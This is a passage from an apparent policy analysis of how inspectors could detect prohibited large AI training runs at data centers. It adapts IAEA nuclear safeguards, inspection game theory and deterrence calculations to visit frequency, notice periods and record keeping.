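Inspectors have the most options if they find the run while it is still going. They can have the chips stopped and the checkpoints secured before anyone has a finished model. Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous training at this stage because, once a model capable of catastrophic harm exists, an agreement has to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which requires more invasive monitoring. Securing the checkpoints is as important as stopping the chips, because a checkpoint from late in a run is already a working model and another site could continue training it.

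Any response takes time, which has to come out of the detection time:

latest useful detection = run duration − response time

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents lasts 12 days. If governments need a week to agree on a response, inspectors would have to find the run within its first five days. On 10,000 H100-equivalents, they would have 109 days. At Colossus 2, the run would finish six days before the response arrived, even if inspectors noticed it in the first minute. Cochran's complaint that diplomacy is slower than bomb-making applies even more strongly here. At the largest sites, only people or equipment already in place and authorized to stop the chips without further negotiation could act in time.

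A low legal limit can give inspectors some time to detect a prohibited run before it produces a dangerous model. A run that will use 10²⁶ FLOP passes a limit of 10²⁴ after 1% of its work. On 100,000 H100-equivalents, it passes the limit within three hours and needs more than eleven days to finish. Inspectors can use those eleven days if models become dangerous only near 10²⁶, but they have no margin if models become dangerous at 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly as a buffer, because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. The limit thus serves part of the purpose of the IAEA's significant quantity, though much weaker evidence supports it.

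A deadline set at the model's first use gives authorities more time only if the developer waits between training the model and using it. Commercial developers normally test a new model and train it further before they release it. Authorities who discovered it in that interval could delete the weights or forbid its release, and they could also watch for the large numbers of chips needed to serve it to the public. But a government that wanted a model for cyberattacks or weapons research wouldn't need a public release and could start using it on the same chips within minutes of finishing training. Scher and colleagues are especially concerned about models that could automate AI research, because the improved methods from that research might make up for limits on hardware.

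An operator can copy a checkpoint while the training run is still under way. The 671-billion-parameter model in NVIDIA's test takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which would fit on a portable drive. The operator could also send it elsewhere in under four minutes over a 25-gigabit-per-second connection. After that, deleting the weights at the data center accomplishes little, because inspectors can't confirm that no other copy exists. Governments could still impose penalties, search for copies and control the chips that someone would need to run the model at scale or improve it. Scher and colleagues take this approach to models whose weights are already public, because they think it's infeasible to prevent people from using them but feasible to prevent large modifications through further training.

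The end of the run is the best basis for a timeliness goal because inspectors can estimate it from the number and type of chips, while the other two moments depend on the operator's decisions. Detection after the run ends shouldn't count as meeting the goal, but it's still useful because it may prevent a second run or the spread of the first model, and the prospect of it may deter operators.

This standard is demanding. At a site with only 10,000 H100-equivalents, the goal for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be at most 28 hours, before subtracting time for the response, so even daily visits would leave almost no time to act.

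An agreement can lengthen the deadline by requiring smaller sites or slower connections between chips. If slower connections cut utilization from 50% to 5%, every run in the table would take ten times as long. The most drastic option is to decommission the chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a state might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it would need for superintelligent AI. They prefer to keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and they accept that this leaves less time to stop a state that breaks the agreement.

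## Calculating the chance that visits catch a run

Without trustworthy records, inspectors can catch a prohibited run only while it is under way, so the timing of their visits determines whether they find it. If evidence survives, one visit can reveal any run since the previous visit, and more frequent visits mainly help inspectors discover it sooner. Choosing visit dates at random matters a great deal when inspectors must catch a run in progress, but sometimes makes no difference when evidence survives.

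### Visits that reveal only a run in progress

Suppose inspectors come every 30 days on dates the operator knows. An operator who starts a 12-day run just after one visit will finish more than two weeks before the next. However good the inspectors are, they have no chance of catching this run or any other that the operator fits between visits. A run longer than the gap has to overlap with at least one visit, but the operator can pause it while the inspectors are there.

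Now suppose the inspectors choose their dates so that a visit is equally likely at every moment, no matter when the last one took place. Three quantities determine the chance of catching a run:

- λ is the average number of visits a year.
- T is the length of the run in years.
- p is the chance that inspectors who visit during the run recognize it. Checking the wrong chips lowers p, and so does giving the operator time to pause.

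In a very short interval of length Δ, the chance of a successful visit is about λpΔ. The run contains T/Δ such intervals, so its chance of escaping in all of them is (1 − λpΔ) multiplied by itself T/Δ times. As the intervals shrink, this approaches exp(−λpT), where exp is the exponential function. Therefore:

detection probability = 1 − exp(−λpT)

With 12 visits a year and a 12-day run, λT is 12 × 12/365, or 0.39. Inspectors then have a 33% chance of catching the run, assuming they always recognize a run that is under way when they visit (p = 1). The table gives the results for four of the run lengths calculated earlier.

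| Run | Chance with 12 visits a year, p = 1 | Chance with 12 visits a year, p = 0.5 | Visits a year for a 90% chance, p = 1 | Visits a year for a 90% chance, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 days (10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 H100-equivalents) | 98% | 85% | 7 | 14 |
| 12 days (10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000) | 33% | 18% | 70 | 140 |
| 28 hours (10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000) | 4% | 2% | 720 | 1,440 |
| 3 hours (10²⁴ FLOP on 100,000) | 0.4% | 0.2% | 6,700 | 13,400 |

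The formula contains λ and p only as a product, so inspectors who recognize half as many runs need twice as many visits for the same chance of catching one. Better tools for recognizing a run could therefore save a lot of travel.

No realistic schedule of visits can reliably catch a three-hour run. One random visit a day would have about a 12% chance. Reaching 90% would take an average of 18 visits a day, which is close to having resident inspectors. Even then, a visit two hours into the run would leave only an hour to stop it.

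If governments need a week to respond, a visit is useful only in the first five days of a 12-day run. With twelve visits a year, the chance that at least one falls in that window is 15%. Raising the chance to 90% would take about 170 visits a year.

An operator gains nothing by splitting a run into pieces, as long as visits can come at any time. The 12-day run would still take about 280 hours of computing if it were spread over 35 nights, so the chance of detection would stay at about a third. If inspectors came only during office hours, however, that chance would drop to zero. If the operator instead used a tenth of the chips for ten times as long, inspectors who checked every chip would have a 98% chance of catching the run. If they checked so few chips that p fell to 0.1, their chance would be 33%.

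Visiting on one random day of each month gives a 36–39% chance of catching a 12-day run if the operator ignores the visits, which is slightly better than making a visit equally likely at every moment. But if the inspectors come on the 5th, an operator who tracks the visits knows that they won't return before the end of the month and can safely finish the run. When a visit is equally likely at every moment, the operator can't use the date of the last one to predict the next. However, the visits sometimes bunch together and leave long gaps. At an average of 12 a year, there is a 14% chance that any given period of 60 days will pass without one.

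### Visits that can reveal earlier runs

If evidence of a run lasts for a time E after the run ends, inspectors can find it at any point in a window of length T + E:

detection probability = 1 − exp(−λp(T + E))

Chips or logs that preserved evidence for 90 days would raise the chance of detecting a three-hour run from 0.4% to 95%, assuming 12 visits a year and p = 1. For a 12-day run, the chance would rise from 33% to over 96%. The chance rises most for short runs because the lifetime of the evidence makes up almost the whole window in which a visit can detect them.

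If the evidence lasts indefinitely, inspectors will eventually find it, and the frequency of visits affects only how long that takes. Inspectors who visit every 30 days will find it within 30 days of the start of the run. If they visit at random times at the same average rate, they will take about 30 days on average, with no upper limit.

The effect of missed evidence depends on why inspectors missed it. If they overlook violations at random half the time, each later visit gives them another chance to find the evidence, and the average delay doubles to about 61 days. If they miss half of all violations because some operators have doctored their logs, later visits will turn up the same false records. The detection probability then stays at 50%, even if the number of visits rises from 12 a year to 120.

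Stored evidence also doesn't make it more likely that inspectors will arrive before the run ends. With 12 visits a year, they would find nearly every 12-day run but would have only a 33% chance of finding a given run before it ended. If the goal is to stop the run, the formula for runs in progress still applies.

### Operators who watch the inspectors

The calculations so far assume that the operator picks a starting date without reacting to the visits. An inspection game is a mathematical model in which the inspectors and the operator each choose the best response to what the other might do. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) presents such games as an extension of statistical testing in which the operator decides whether there is a violation to find, whereas in an ordinary test nobody chooses whether the hypothesis is true.

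Dresher (1962) worked out one of the earliest of these games at the RAND Corporation, in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. He had military production limits and a nuclear test ban in mind. Inspectors spread a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods. The operator can count the visits and may violate the agreement once. Inspectors catch the violation only if they visit in the same period, so the game fits runs that leave no evidence.

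In a two-month example, inspectors have one visit, and the chance that they come in the first month is x. A successful run is worth 1 to the operator, a caught run is worth −1, and compliance is worth 0. An operator who trains in the first month can expect a gain of (1 − x) − x, or 1 − 2x. An operator who waits can see whether the inspectors have used their visit. If they have, the operator can train safely in the second month and gain 1. If they haven't, they are certain to come in the second month, so the operator complies and gains 0. Waiting is therefore worth x.

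The inspectors do best when both options are worth the same to the operator. Setting 1 − 2x equal to x gives x = 1/3, and the operator can expect a gain of 1/3 either way. If the inspectors were more likely than that to come in the first month, the operator could expect more than 1/3 by waiting. If they were less likely to, it could expect more than 1/3 by training immediately.

If the operator couldn't see the visit, the inspectors could choose each month with equal probability. A run in either month would be equally likely to succeed or fail, so the operator's average gain would be zero. Seeing that the last visit has been used is therefore worth a third of a successful run to the operator. The table shows the same calculation for slightly longer games.

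| Months | Visits | Chance of a visit in the first month | Operator's expected gain, seeing visits | Operator's expected gain, not seeing visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 3/7 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4/11 | 0.27 | 0 |

The third and fourth columns follow from a general solution by von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*. For n periods and m visits, with a penalty equal to the gain, an operator who sees the visits can expect

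C(n − 1, m) ÷ [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m periods out of n. With six visits in twelve months, this is 462/2,510, or 0.18. An operator who couldn't see them would gain nothing on average.

Inspectors usually don't know whether an earlier run has already escaped them. Von Stengel extends the game to several violations with different rewards and finds that the best inspection plan doesn't depend on how many have already succeeded, as long as each violation's penalty is proportional to its reward. Inspectors can then follow the same plan without knowing what they have missed.

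The inspectors can do better still by committing to the plan. When they believe that an operator is complying, they may be tempted to save their visits, and an operator who expects this has more reason to cheat. In von Stengel's analysis, if the inspectors announce the probabilities and use a verifiable random device to choose when to visit, the operator complies for as long as any visits remain. In the two-month game, the operator then cheats only if the inspectors use their visit in the first month, which happens one time in three.

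That remaining violation happens because the number of visits is fixed and known. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency of inspection and use a public random device. The operator would then never know that a visit was the last one and that the rest of the year was safe for a violation.

### Random dates and the delay in detection

When evidence survives, inspectors aim to find it soon. In *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (1982), Diamond looks for the plan with the shortest expected delay against an operator who chooses the worst possible moment to start a violation. The number of inspections is fixed, and the operator can't see them. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes a version in which any inspection reveals a violation that began earlier, and a thorough inspection at the end of the year finds whatever is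 left.

Suppose there is one inspection during the year and another at the end. If the first is on a known date in the middle of the year, a run that starts on the first day or just after that inspection goes undetected for half a year. With Diamond's random date, the longest expected delay before detection is 1/e (about 0.368) of a year, or 134 days.

Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, explain why the operator and the inspectors both have to randomize their timing. An operator that knew the inspection date would start a run just afterwards, and inspectors who knew the start date would come immediately after it.

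In Diamond's method, inspectors draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and visit when a fraction 1 − exp(−u) of the year has passed. If they draw 0.5, they visit on day 144. They never visit after day 231, because the final inspection would soon catch a run that started that late. The operator's best reply is to start the run on the first day with a probability of 37% and otherwise to choose a random date before day 231.

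| Inspections before the final one | Worst expected delay, equally spaced dates | Worst expected delay, random dates the operator can't see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 183 days | 134 days |
| 2 | 122 days | 78 days |
| 3 | 91 days | 55 days |
| 12 | 28 days | 15 days |

This advantage disappears if the operator can see the inspections. With Diamond's method, a single random number fixes all the dates for the year, so an operator who knew the method and saw the first inspection could calculate the rest. In *Playing for time*, Avenhaus and Canty (2005) studied a game in which both sides can adjust their plans during the year. Avenhaus and Krieger show that equally spaced dates are optimal for error-free inspections that the operator can see. The delay is then 1/(k + 1) of the year for k inspections, as in the middle column.

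A team of inspectors is hard to hide from the people who run the building, so the right-hand column applies mostly to remote checks of instruments or stored records. If the evidence is secure, scheduled visits can therefore be as good as random ones. If the operator could destroy the evidence before a known date, the inspectors would again have to catch runs in progress, and would need random dates to do so.

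Inspection errors lengthen the delay. If a single unseen inspection misses half of all violations, the worst expected delay rises from 134 to 221 days. False alarms add less delay in this model. Rothenstein and Zamir assume that a false alarm shows the operator that the inspection has taken place, so the operator can then commit a violation without being detected until the end of the year. By their formula, a 10% false alarm rate with no missed violations raises the expected delay by only about three days.

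### How much detection is enough to deter

Inspectors don't have to catch most violators to make violation a bad bet. Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus's *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) says that inspections deter if an operator can expect to gain less from breaking the rules than from following them. Suppose that compliance is worth zero, a successful run brings a gain, and detection stops the run and brings a penalty. With detection probability P, the expected result of a violation is (1 − P) × gain − P × penalty. This is negative if

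P > gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same threshold for arms control. P has to exceed 50% if the penalty equals the gain, 25% if it is three times the gain, and 10% if it is nine times the gain.

Combining this with the formula for random visits gives the number of visits needed for deterrence:

λ > ln(1 + gain/penalty) ÷ (pT)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 12-day run with p = 1, inspectors would need about 21 visits a year if the penalty equals the gain, and 9 if it is three times the gain. Both are far below the 70 needed for a 90% chance of detection. Penalties can't make up for very short runs, though. With 12 visits a year, deterring a 28-hour run would take a penalty about 26 times the gain, and deterring a three-hour run would take one more than 240 times the gain.

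Avenhaus and Krieger reach a similar condition by dividing the year into L periods, each as long as the time inspectors have to detect a violation. If inspectors visit in k randomly chosen periods, their chance of timely detection is pk/L. For 12-day runs, a year has about 30 periods, so 12 visits give a 40% chance at p = 1. This is higher than the 33% in the first table because two visits never fall in the same period.

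In one illustration, night watchmen guard a museum where a theft takes 15 minutes, so a 12-hour shift has 48 periods in which a theft could happen. If the penalty is three times the gain and the watchmen never miss a thief, they have to cover more than a quarter of the periods to deter theft, which is about 12 rounds a night, or one an hour.

The same condition sets a minimum for the quality of each visit. Even if inspectors visited once in every period, their chance of timely detection would be only p, so they couldn't deter the operator if p were below the threshold. For example, if the penalty equals the gain, inspectors who recognize only 40% of the runs they walk in on can't deter violations with one visit per period. They would need better tools or a larger penalty.

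Deterrence is harder if detection comes after the run has ended, because the violator may keep the model. If so, the violator's expected result is gain − P × penalty, so deterrence requires P to exceed gain ÷ penalty. For a penalty three times the gain, the threshold rises from 25% to 33%. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, even certain detection is not enough. Inspectors could therefore have an excellent chance of finding a run from stored evidence and still not deter it.

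False accusations also weaken deterrence, because they make compliance less attractive. At a data center, inspectors might mistake permitted fine-tuning for a prohibited run. In Avenhaus's model, the threshold becomes (gain + expected loss from false accusations) ÷ (gain + penalty). If the penalty is three times the gain, a 10% chance of a false accusation that causes a loss equal to the gain would raise the threshold from 25% to 27.5%.

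### Rational violators and credible penalties

These thresholds assume that the operator weighs gains against penalties, knows the detection probability and expects to pay the penalty if inspectors find the run. Arms control officials have often objected to the analysis's starting premise that a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that the only way to show that compliance is a state's best choice is to work out what would happen if it cheated. This is a good defense of the method, but it doesn't show that governments make such calculations.

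Ticket inspections on public transport in Munich provide a better test. Avenhaus models each passenger as comparing the fare with the expected fine. Inspectors should check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, so that paying and dodging cost the same on average. Avenhaus also predicts that enough passengers will dodge the fare for the fines to cover the cost of inspections.

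Munich checked tickets at close to the recommended rate, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus gives two likely reasons: regular fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before they could check tickets, and inspectors didn't allow enough for differences in when and how often people travel. Some passengers may also have paid out of honesty, which isn't in the model and would also reduce the fines. Honest passengers need fewer checks, whereas dodgers who recognize inspectors make the real detection probability lower than planned.

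Evidence from governments is harder to find, and a data center agreement would involve few operators and very large stakes. Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledge that the gains and penalties can be estimated only imprecisely. A government that expected a new model to give it a decisive military advantage, or feared that a rival was about to get one, might value the gain so highly that no available penalty could deter it. A government could also misjudge its chance of detection. Inspectors can publish λ, but p depends on how well they recognize a run and how well the operator hides it. Each side knows only part of this.

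The penalty is also uncertain, because other governments have to agree to impose it. With a penalty three times the gain, deterrence normally requires a detection probability of 25%. If the operator thinks there is a 50% chance that governments will impose the penalty, the requirement rises to 40%, and at a 10% chance it rises to 77%. With 12-day runs and p = 1, the number of random visits needed each year would rise from 9 to about 16 at a 50% chance and about 45 at a 10% chance. If the operator expects no penalty, stopping the run would still deny it the model, but it would lose little by trying again.

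## Carrying out random inspections at short notice

Random dates help only if operators can't learn of a visit in advance and inspectors can still check what happened before they arrived. The IAEA deals with this by using short notice random inspections, mainly at plants that make reactor fuel, and limited frequency unannounced access at plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges.

### Fuel plants and the sealed mailbox

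A fuel fabrication plant takes in cylinders of uranium hexafluoride and ships out fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that go into a reactor. Inspectors who come once a month can measure only what is on site that day, so they miss anything that arrived and left between visits. *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification* (Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues, 1994) describes a way to cover the whole year with a few visits. Every day the operator files data on new cylinders and assemblies in a "mailbox", a record the operator can't change afterwards, and then keeps each item on site for an agreed time. Inspectors come on random dates, open the mailbox and measure a random sample of the items it lists.

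The method works because the operator has to commit to a figure first. Suppose an operator wants to remove uranium from an assembly and report the assembly as full. The false figure has to go into the mailbox before the operator knows whether inspectors will come while the assembly is still in storage. If they do come, it's too late to correct it. If the sampled items match their declarations at every visit, inspectors can draw statistical conclusions about all the items declared that year, including those they never saw. This inference is valid under three conditions:

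- Every item has a chance of selection, which means that it stays on site long enough to overlap with a possible inspection date.
- The operator declares the contents of each item before knowing which ones inspectors will check.
- The operator doesn't alter an item between its selection and its measurement.

The IAEA tried this in 1993 at a Westinghouse fuel plant in Columbia, South Carolina. The mailbox was a desktop computer in a sealed aluminum box, with the keyboard locked inside and only a floppy disk drive within reach. Plant staff submitted a disk each working day and also faxed the data to Vienna. Over six months the computer recorded about 2,700 transactions on some 1,000 assemblies. About 80% of the entries for new assemblies came one day after production and another 15% three days after, because nobody filed data on weekends.

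Inspectors arrived unannounced eight times. They unsealed the box, copied the data entered since their last visit, asked the plant for its inventory list, and went with escorts to the storage areas to count items and seal the ones they had picked. The plant took an average of 1.25 hours to produce its list, and the inspectors needed about three hours from arrival to identify the assemblies they would check. Each visit lasted two or three days, and inspectors took most measurements after the first day. On a typical visit the plant had 160 assemblies in stock, of which 24 were still within the planned holding time. Inspectors checked about three of these with a gamma detector and took more precise neutron measurements of about two.

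Fishbone and colleagues concluded that the visits and the mailbox were both practical at a large plant, but the holding time was harder to achieve. The plant was meant to hold assemblies for seven days, and later for four, but it packed about 40% of them within seven days and 20% within four because it had fuel to deliver. Inspectors also found mismatches between the mailbox, the plant's list and the actual stock. They had to check source documents to trace these to data errors, software limits, items they couldn't reach and the normal movement of material. Westinghouse cooperated throughout, so the test provides little evidence of how the method would work against an operator who was trying to cheat.

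Inspectors can accept a shorter holding time if they visit more often. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, worked out which combinations of holding time and inspection frequency would give a 50% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity of low-enriched uranium from a medium-sized enrichment plant.

| Random visits a year | Days the operator holds each cylinder | Days per visit |
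|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 | 5 |
| 10 | 20 | 3 |
| 14 | 14 | 3 |
| 18 | 11 | 2 |

The number of visits multiplied by the holding time in days is 200 or just under in every row, so halving the holding time takes about twice as many visits. Boyer and colleagues thought that 10 to 14 visits would suit both sides, since operators wouldn't tolerate holding cylinders for a month and the IAEA wouldn't want to travel 18 times. The IAEA notes in its 2019 guidance on enrichment plants that random visits combined with a mailbox can meet the same requirements with fewer inspection days a year.

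### Unannounced access to centrifuge halls

The cascade halls of an enrichment plant are the most important place to inspect and also the most secret. They hold centrifuges connected in stages by pipes, which an operator could rearrange to make highly enriched uranium. Governments and companies guard centrifuge designs closely, partly because a state that learned them could build its own plant. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reports that disagreements, especially about inspectors' access to sensitive areas, delayed a standard approach to inspecting these plants for more than a decade.

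The Hexapartite Safeguards Project began in November 1980 and took two and a half years. It brought together the United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands with inspectors from the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear agency. Walker uses government documents released since then to show that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands struggled to agree on a common position, even though they ran a joint enrichment business. By late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own arrangement for the plant at Almelo. Menzel (1984), in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, describes the project's aim as credible inspection that would protect sensitive information and limit the burden on operators.

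Under the resulting arrangement, called limited frequency unannounced access, operators agreed to let inspectors into the cascade halls within two hours, either during an announced routine visit or unannounced on a random date. For plants of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year (the usual measure of enrichment capacity), the project expected 12 to 15 routine visits a year outside the halls and 4 to 12 inside them.

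Inside the halls, inspectors look for changed piping and for places where someone could add or withdraw uranium. According to the IAEA, they may also measure radiation, swab surfaces, take samples of nuclear material and check seals. They don't need to see inside a centrifuge. The IAEA suggests fixed inspection routes that show the pipes but hide secret equipment. Operators should use curtains or covers only where restricting access isn't enough, and sensitive drawings can stay at the plant under the seals of both the state and the agency. Operators can probably accept a two-hour deadline more easily when they know exactly what inspectors will see.

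The arrangement did not solve the problem Miller described, in which an operator feeds undeclared uranium through the declared machines. By 2006 the IAEA was visiting centrifuge plants as many as 17 to 21 times a year and still couldn't detect this, according to Boyer and colleagues. They proposed that operators use the mailbox to declare, almost in real time, each cylinder they connected to the process. Inspectors would arrive at random and compare the connected cylinders with the declarations. If an operator secretly used 20% of a plant's capacity, making one significant quantity would take 19 days, and 13 random visits a year would give a 50% chance that at least one fell within that time. The earlier formula for random visits gives almost exactly the same answer.

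Boyer and colleagues also considered what an operator could do between the announcement and the inspectors' arrival at the equipment. They suggested cameras at the connection points, which the IAEA could switch on when it announced the visit. The inspectors could then see whether anyone had removed a cylinder while they waited to enter.

In January 2023, inspectors on an unannounced visit to Iran's Fordow enrichment plant discovered modifications that Iran should have reported, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). But equipment modifications normally remain until someone reverses them, so a random visit is more likely to catch them than a computing job that may run for a few hours.

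### Notice periods and practical limits

The legal minimum depends on the kind of access and, for routine visits, on the material at the plant. The IAEA lists these periods:

| Kind of access | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| Routine inspection of a plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 24 hours |
| Routine inspection of any other plant | One week |
| Complementary access, the wider access that states grant under an additional protocol | 24 hours |
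| Complementary access to another place on a site that inspectors are already visiting | Two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances |
| A randomly chosen portion of routine inspections | None |

Under the two-hour rule, inspectors can announce a routine visit a week ahead without revealing which other building on the site they will ask to see. But they have to make that request in writing and give their reasons.

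Even when inspectors arrive without notice, they may have to wait to enter. In Switzerland, the *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021* (2021) requires access within two hours. This period starts when the inspectors arrive, according to the English translation, but when they announce the inspection, according to the German text. The difference matters only if they announce it before arriving, for example by calling from the airport, in which case the German deadline is earlier. The ordinance also makes the Swiss energy office responsible for protecting confidential data during a visit and lets it decide, after consulting the site, whether inspectors may see sensitive information. A dispute about this on arrival could easily take up the two hours.

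Surprise is also hard because inspectors have to enter the country. The IAEA's Board approves each inspector, and the agency proposes them to states, which can refuse. A state that requires a visa for every trip would know roughly when to expect a visit, so the Model Additional Protocol requires states to issue multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. Even then, border officials see inspectors arrive. Teams can reduce this problem by basing themselves in the region or spending several weeks in a country with many sites, where their arrival doesn't reveal which site they will visit or when.

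Two further rules make visits more predictable. The standard safeguards agreement asks the IAEA to tell states, where practicable, the general periods in which it expects to inspect, including for unannounced visits. Some states also don't allow unannounced access to centrifuge halls at night, on weekends or on holidays. The agreement also lets states send escorts with inspectors, as long as the escorts don't delay them. An inspector who arrives at 3 a.m. may find no escort available, so an agreement that relies on surprise should require sites to have escorts on call at all hours.

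### The same procedure at a data center

The mailbox could carry over to data centers fairly directly. Before each job starts, the operator would declare which chips it will use, which model it will run or train, and how much computation has already gone into that model. A secure computer would record the time of each entry and prevent later changes. Daily filing was good enough for fuel assemblies that stayed in storage for days. But at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes three hours, so it could start and finish between daily reports.

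The inspecting body would then choose dates at random. It could draw each morning, with a one in thirty chance of a visit that day, which gives about 12 visits a year. There would be no list of future dates to leak, and even the inspectors wouldn't know whether there would be a visit the next day. Using a public random device of the kind von Stengel suggests would also show that the body hadn't picked dates for political reasons.

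Notice periods used for nuclear plants would be far too long for data centers. Two hours' notice leaves little time to re-pipe a centrifuge hall and remove all traces of the work, but a data center operator can stop a computing job in seconds. Developers have to be good at stopping and resuming runs because large runs often break down. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. After each one, the run continued from a saved checkpoint. With a week's notice, an operator with 10,000 H100-equivalents could start and finish six runs of 10²⁴ FLOP before the inspectors arrived.

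Shortening the notice from a week to two hours helps against an operator who needs time to finish a run. It does little against one who is ready to pause it, because stopping a job takes less time than walking from the gate to the computer hall. To reliably catch a run in progress, inspectors would need to be inside already or have a record of what the chips were doing before anyone knew about the visit.

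For this reason, operators should be required to keep records even before an inspection is announced. Starting cameras at the announcement makes sense at an enrichment plant because disconnecting a cylinder takes time and is visible. At a data center, a recording that starts then may show only idle chips. A continuous recording that keeps, say, the past 30 days would show what the chips were doing an hour earlier. The announcement would then only need to forbid the operator from deleting or overwriting anything.

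An IAEA system could serve as a model for this. At some plants, software compares the operator's declarations with data from the agency's instruments and signals when the operator may take an irreversible step, such as welding a canister of spent fuel shut before long-term storage. A data center could likewise wait for permission before erasing old logs or removing chips.

Holding records is much less disruptive than holding fuel. Keeping a fuel assembly in storage makes the customer wait, but a chip can start its next job as soon as the record of the last one is saved. Data centers could therefore have much longer holding times and fewer visits. If records are kept for 180 days, six random visits a year give a 95% chance that at least one happens while a given record still exists. If they are kept for 14 days, the chance is 21%. This only works if the operator can't falsify the records.

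Once inside, inspectors would compare the mailbox with the records and with the chips themselves. They wouldn't need to check every chip. The IAEA estimates the required sample with

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, D is the number of defective ones and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. A site with 10,000 H100s in servers of eight has 1,250 servers. If a prohibited run uses a tenth of them, inspectors who check 23 random servers have a 90% chance of including at least one that belongs to the run. If the run uses 1% of them, they have to check about 200. Both figures assume that inspectors recognize the run whenever they look at the right server.

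Inspectors have to choose the servers after arriving, and the operator must not change them before the check. In the Westinghouse test, seals prevented such changes. Inspectors can't seal a running server in the same way without interrupting customers' work, so they would have to copy the relevant records at once or watch the selected servers remotely until they reached them. If choosing what to check took three hours, as it did at Westinghouse, many short runs would be over by then.

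Fixed routes and covers should be easier to arrange at a data center than at an enrichment plant, because a rack of standard chips reveals little from the outside. The sensitive information is the model weights, training methods and customers' data, which inspectors might see when they check what a chip is doing. An agreement would have to specify which records inspectors can read, or they would have to negotiate access during the first unannounced visit.

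### Visiting several sites at once

Inspectors sometimes visit several nuclear plants at once so that one can't cover a shortage with material borrowed from another. In its 2017 guidance on fuel plants, the IAEA recommends either simultaneous or random inspections to counter such borrowing, along with checks on all material received. Random visits at short notice can replace simultaneous ones because the plants have no time to arrange a loan. A mailbox helps because each plant has already declared its stock.

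Inspectors who record chips' serial numbers can notice if the same chips turn up at two sites, so the better reason to visit data centers simultaneously is that one training run can use several sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines runs divided among many small, unregistered groups of chips that communicate over ordinary internet connections. Rahman considers short-notice challenge inspections particularly effective against these runs, because evidence from a single site could expose the rest. But with some newer training methods, a run can continue after losing part of the network, so Rahman recommends coordinating inspections across all the suspected sites instead of visiting them one by one.

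The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Rahman works, makes the same argument for its draft treaty in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). The post says that the United States and China could inspect sites at random or because they suspect such a network, and that inspections "may find evidence" linking one site to the others. Neither publication tested this on a real network.

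Coordinated visits are useful for following up a suspicion, but they are a poor way to find a run in the first place. Suppose ten declared sites share a 12-day run and each receives 12 random visits a year. If inspectors visit all ten sites on the same dates, they have a 33% chance of arriving during the run. If they draw dates separately for each site, they have 120 random dates instead of 12, and the chance rises to 98%. This assumes that inspectors at any one site can recognize its share of the run, which may be difficult. Separate dates also require fewer staff, because one team can visit the sites in turn, while simultaneous visits need ten teams. It would make sense to spread out routine visits and keep enough inspectors in reserve for a coordinated search if inspectors find something suspicious on a routine visit.

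### Field studies of predictability and frequency

Nobody has run an experiment on whether governments cheat less under random inspections, but economists have studied how companies and cities respond to the timing and number of ordinary regulatory checks.

The best evidence on what happens when inspection dates are known in advance comes from air pollution monitoring in the United States. Many monitors under the Clean Air Act sample the air only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the calendar in advance. Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) used daily satellite measurements and found that particle pollution near these monitors was about 1.6% lower on sampling days than on other days. The gap was larger when a city was at high risk of breaking the federal standard, and cities issued more air quality warnings on sampling days, which suggests that local governments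 helped coordinate the reductions.

Polluters and officials adjusted to a public calendar even though many separate sources had to change their behavior. A data center operator could adjust more easily, because it would have to give only one order. The effect could also be larger than 1.6%, which is an average over many places, most of which may have done nothing. Traffic or heating can't stop for a day, but an operator who knew the date of a visit could pause all of a prohibited run. Zou could detect the pattern only because satellites provided an independent record of the days between samples, which is a useful precedent for data center inspections.

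In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson studied whether inspections change behavior after the inspectors leave. California's workplace safety agency had chosen some employers in dangerous industries for inspection at random, so the researchers could compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but weren't picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. They found no detectable harm to employment, sales or the companies' survival.

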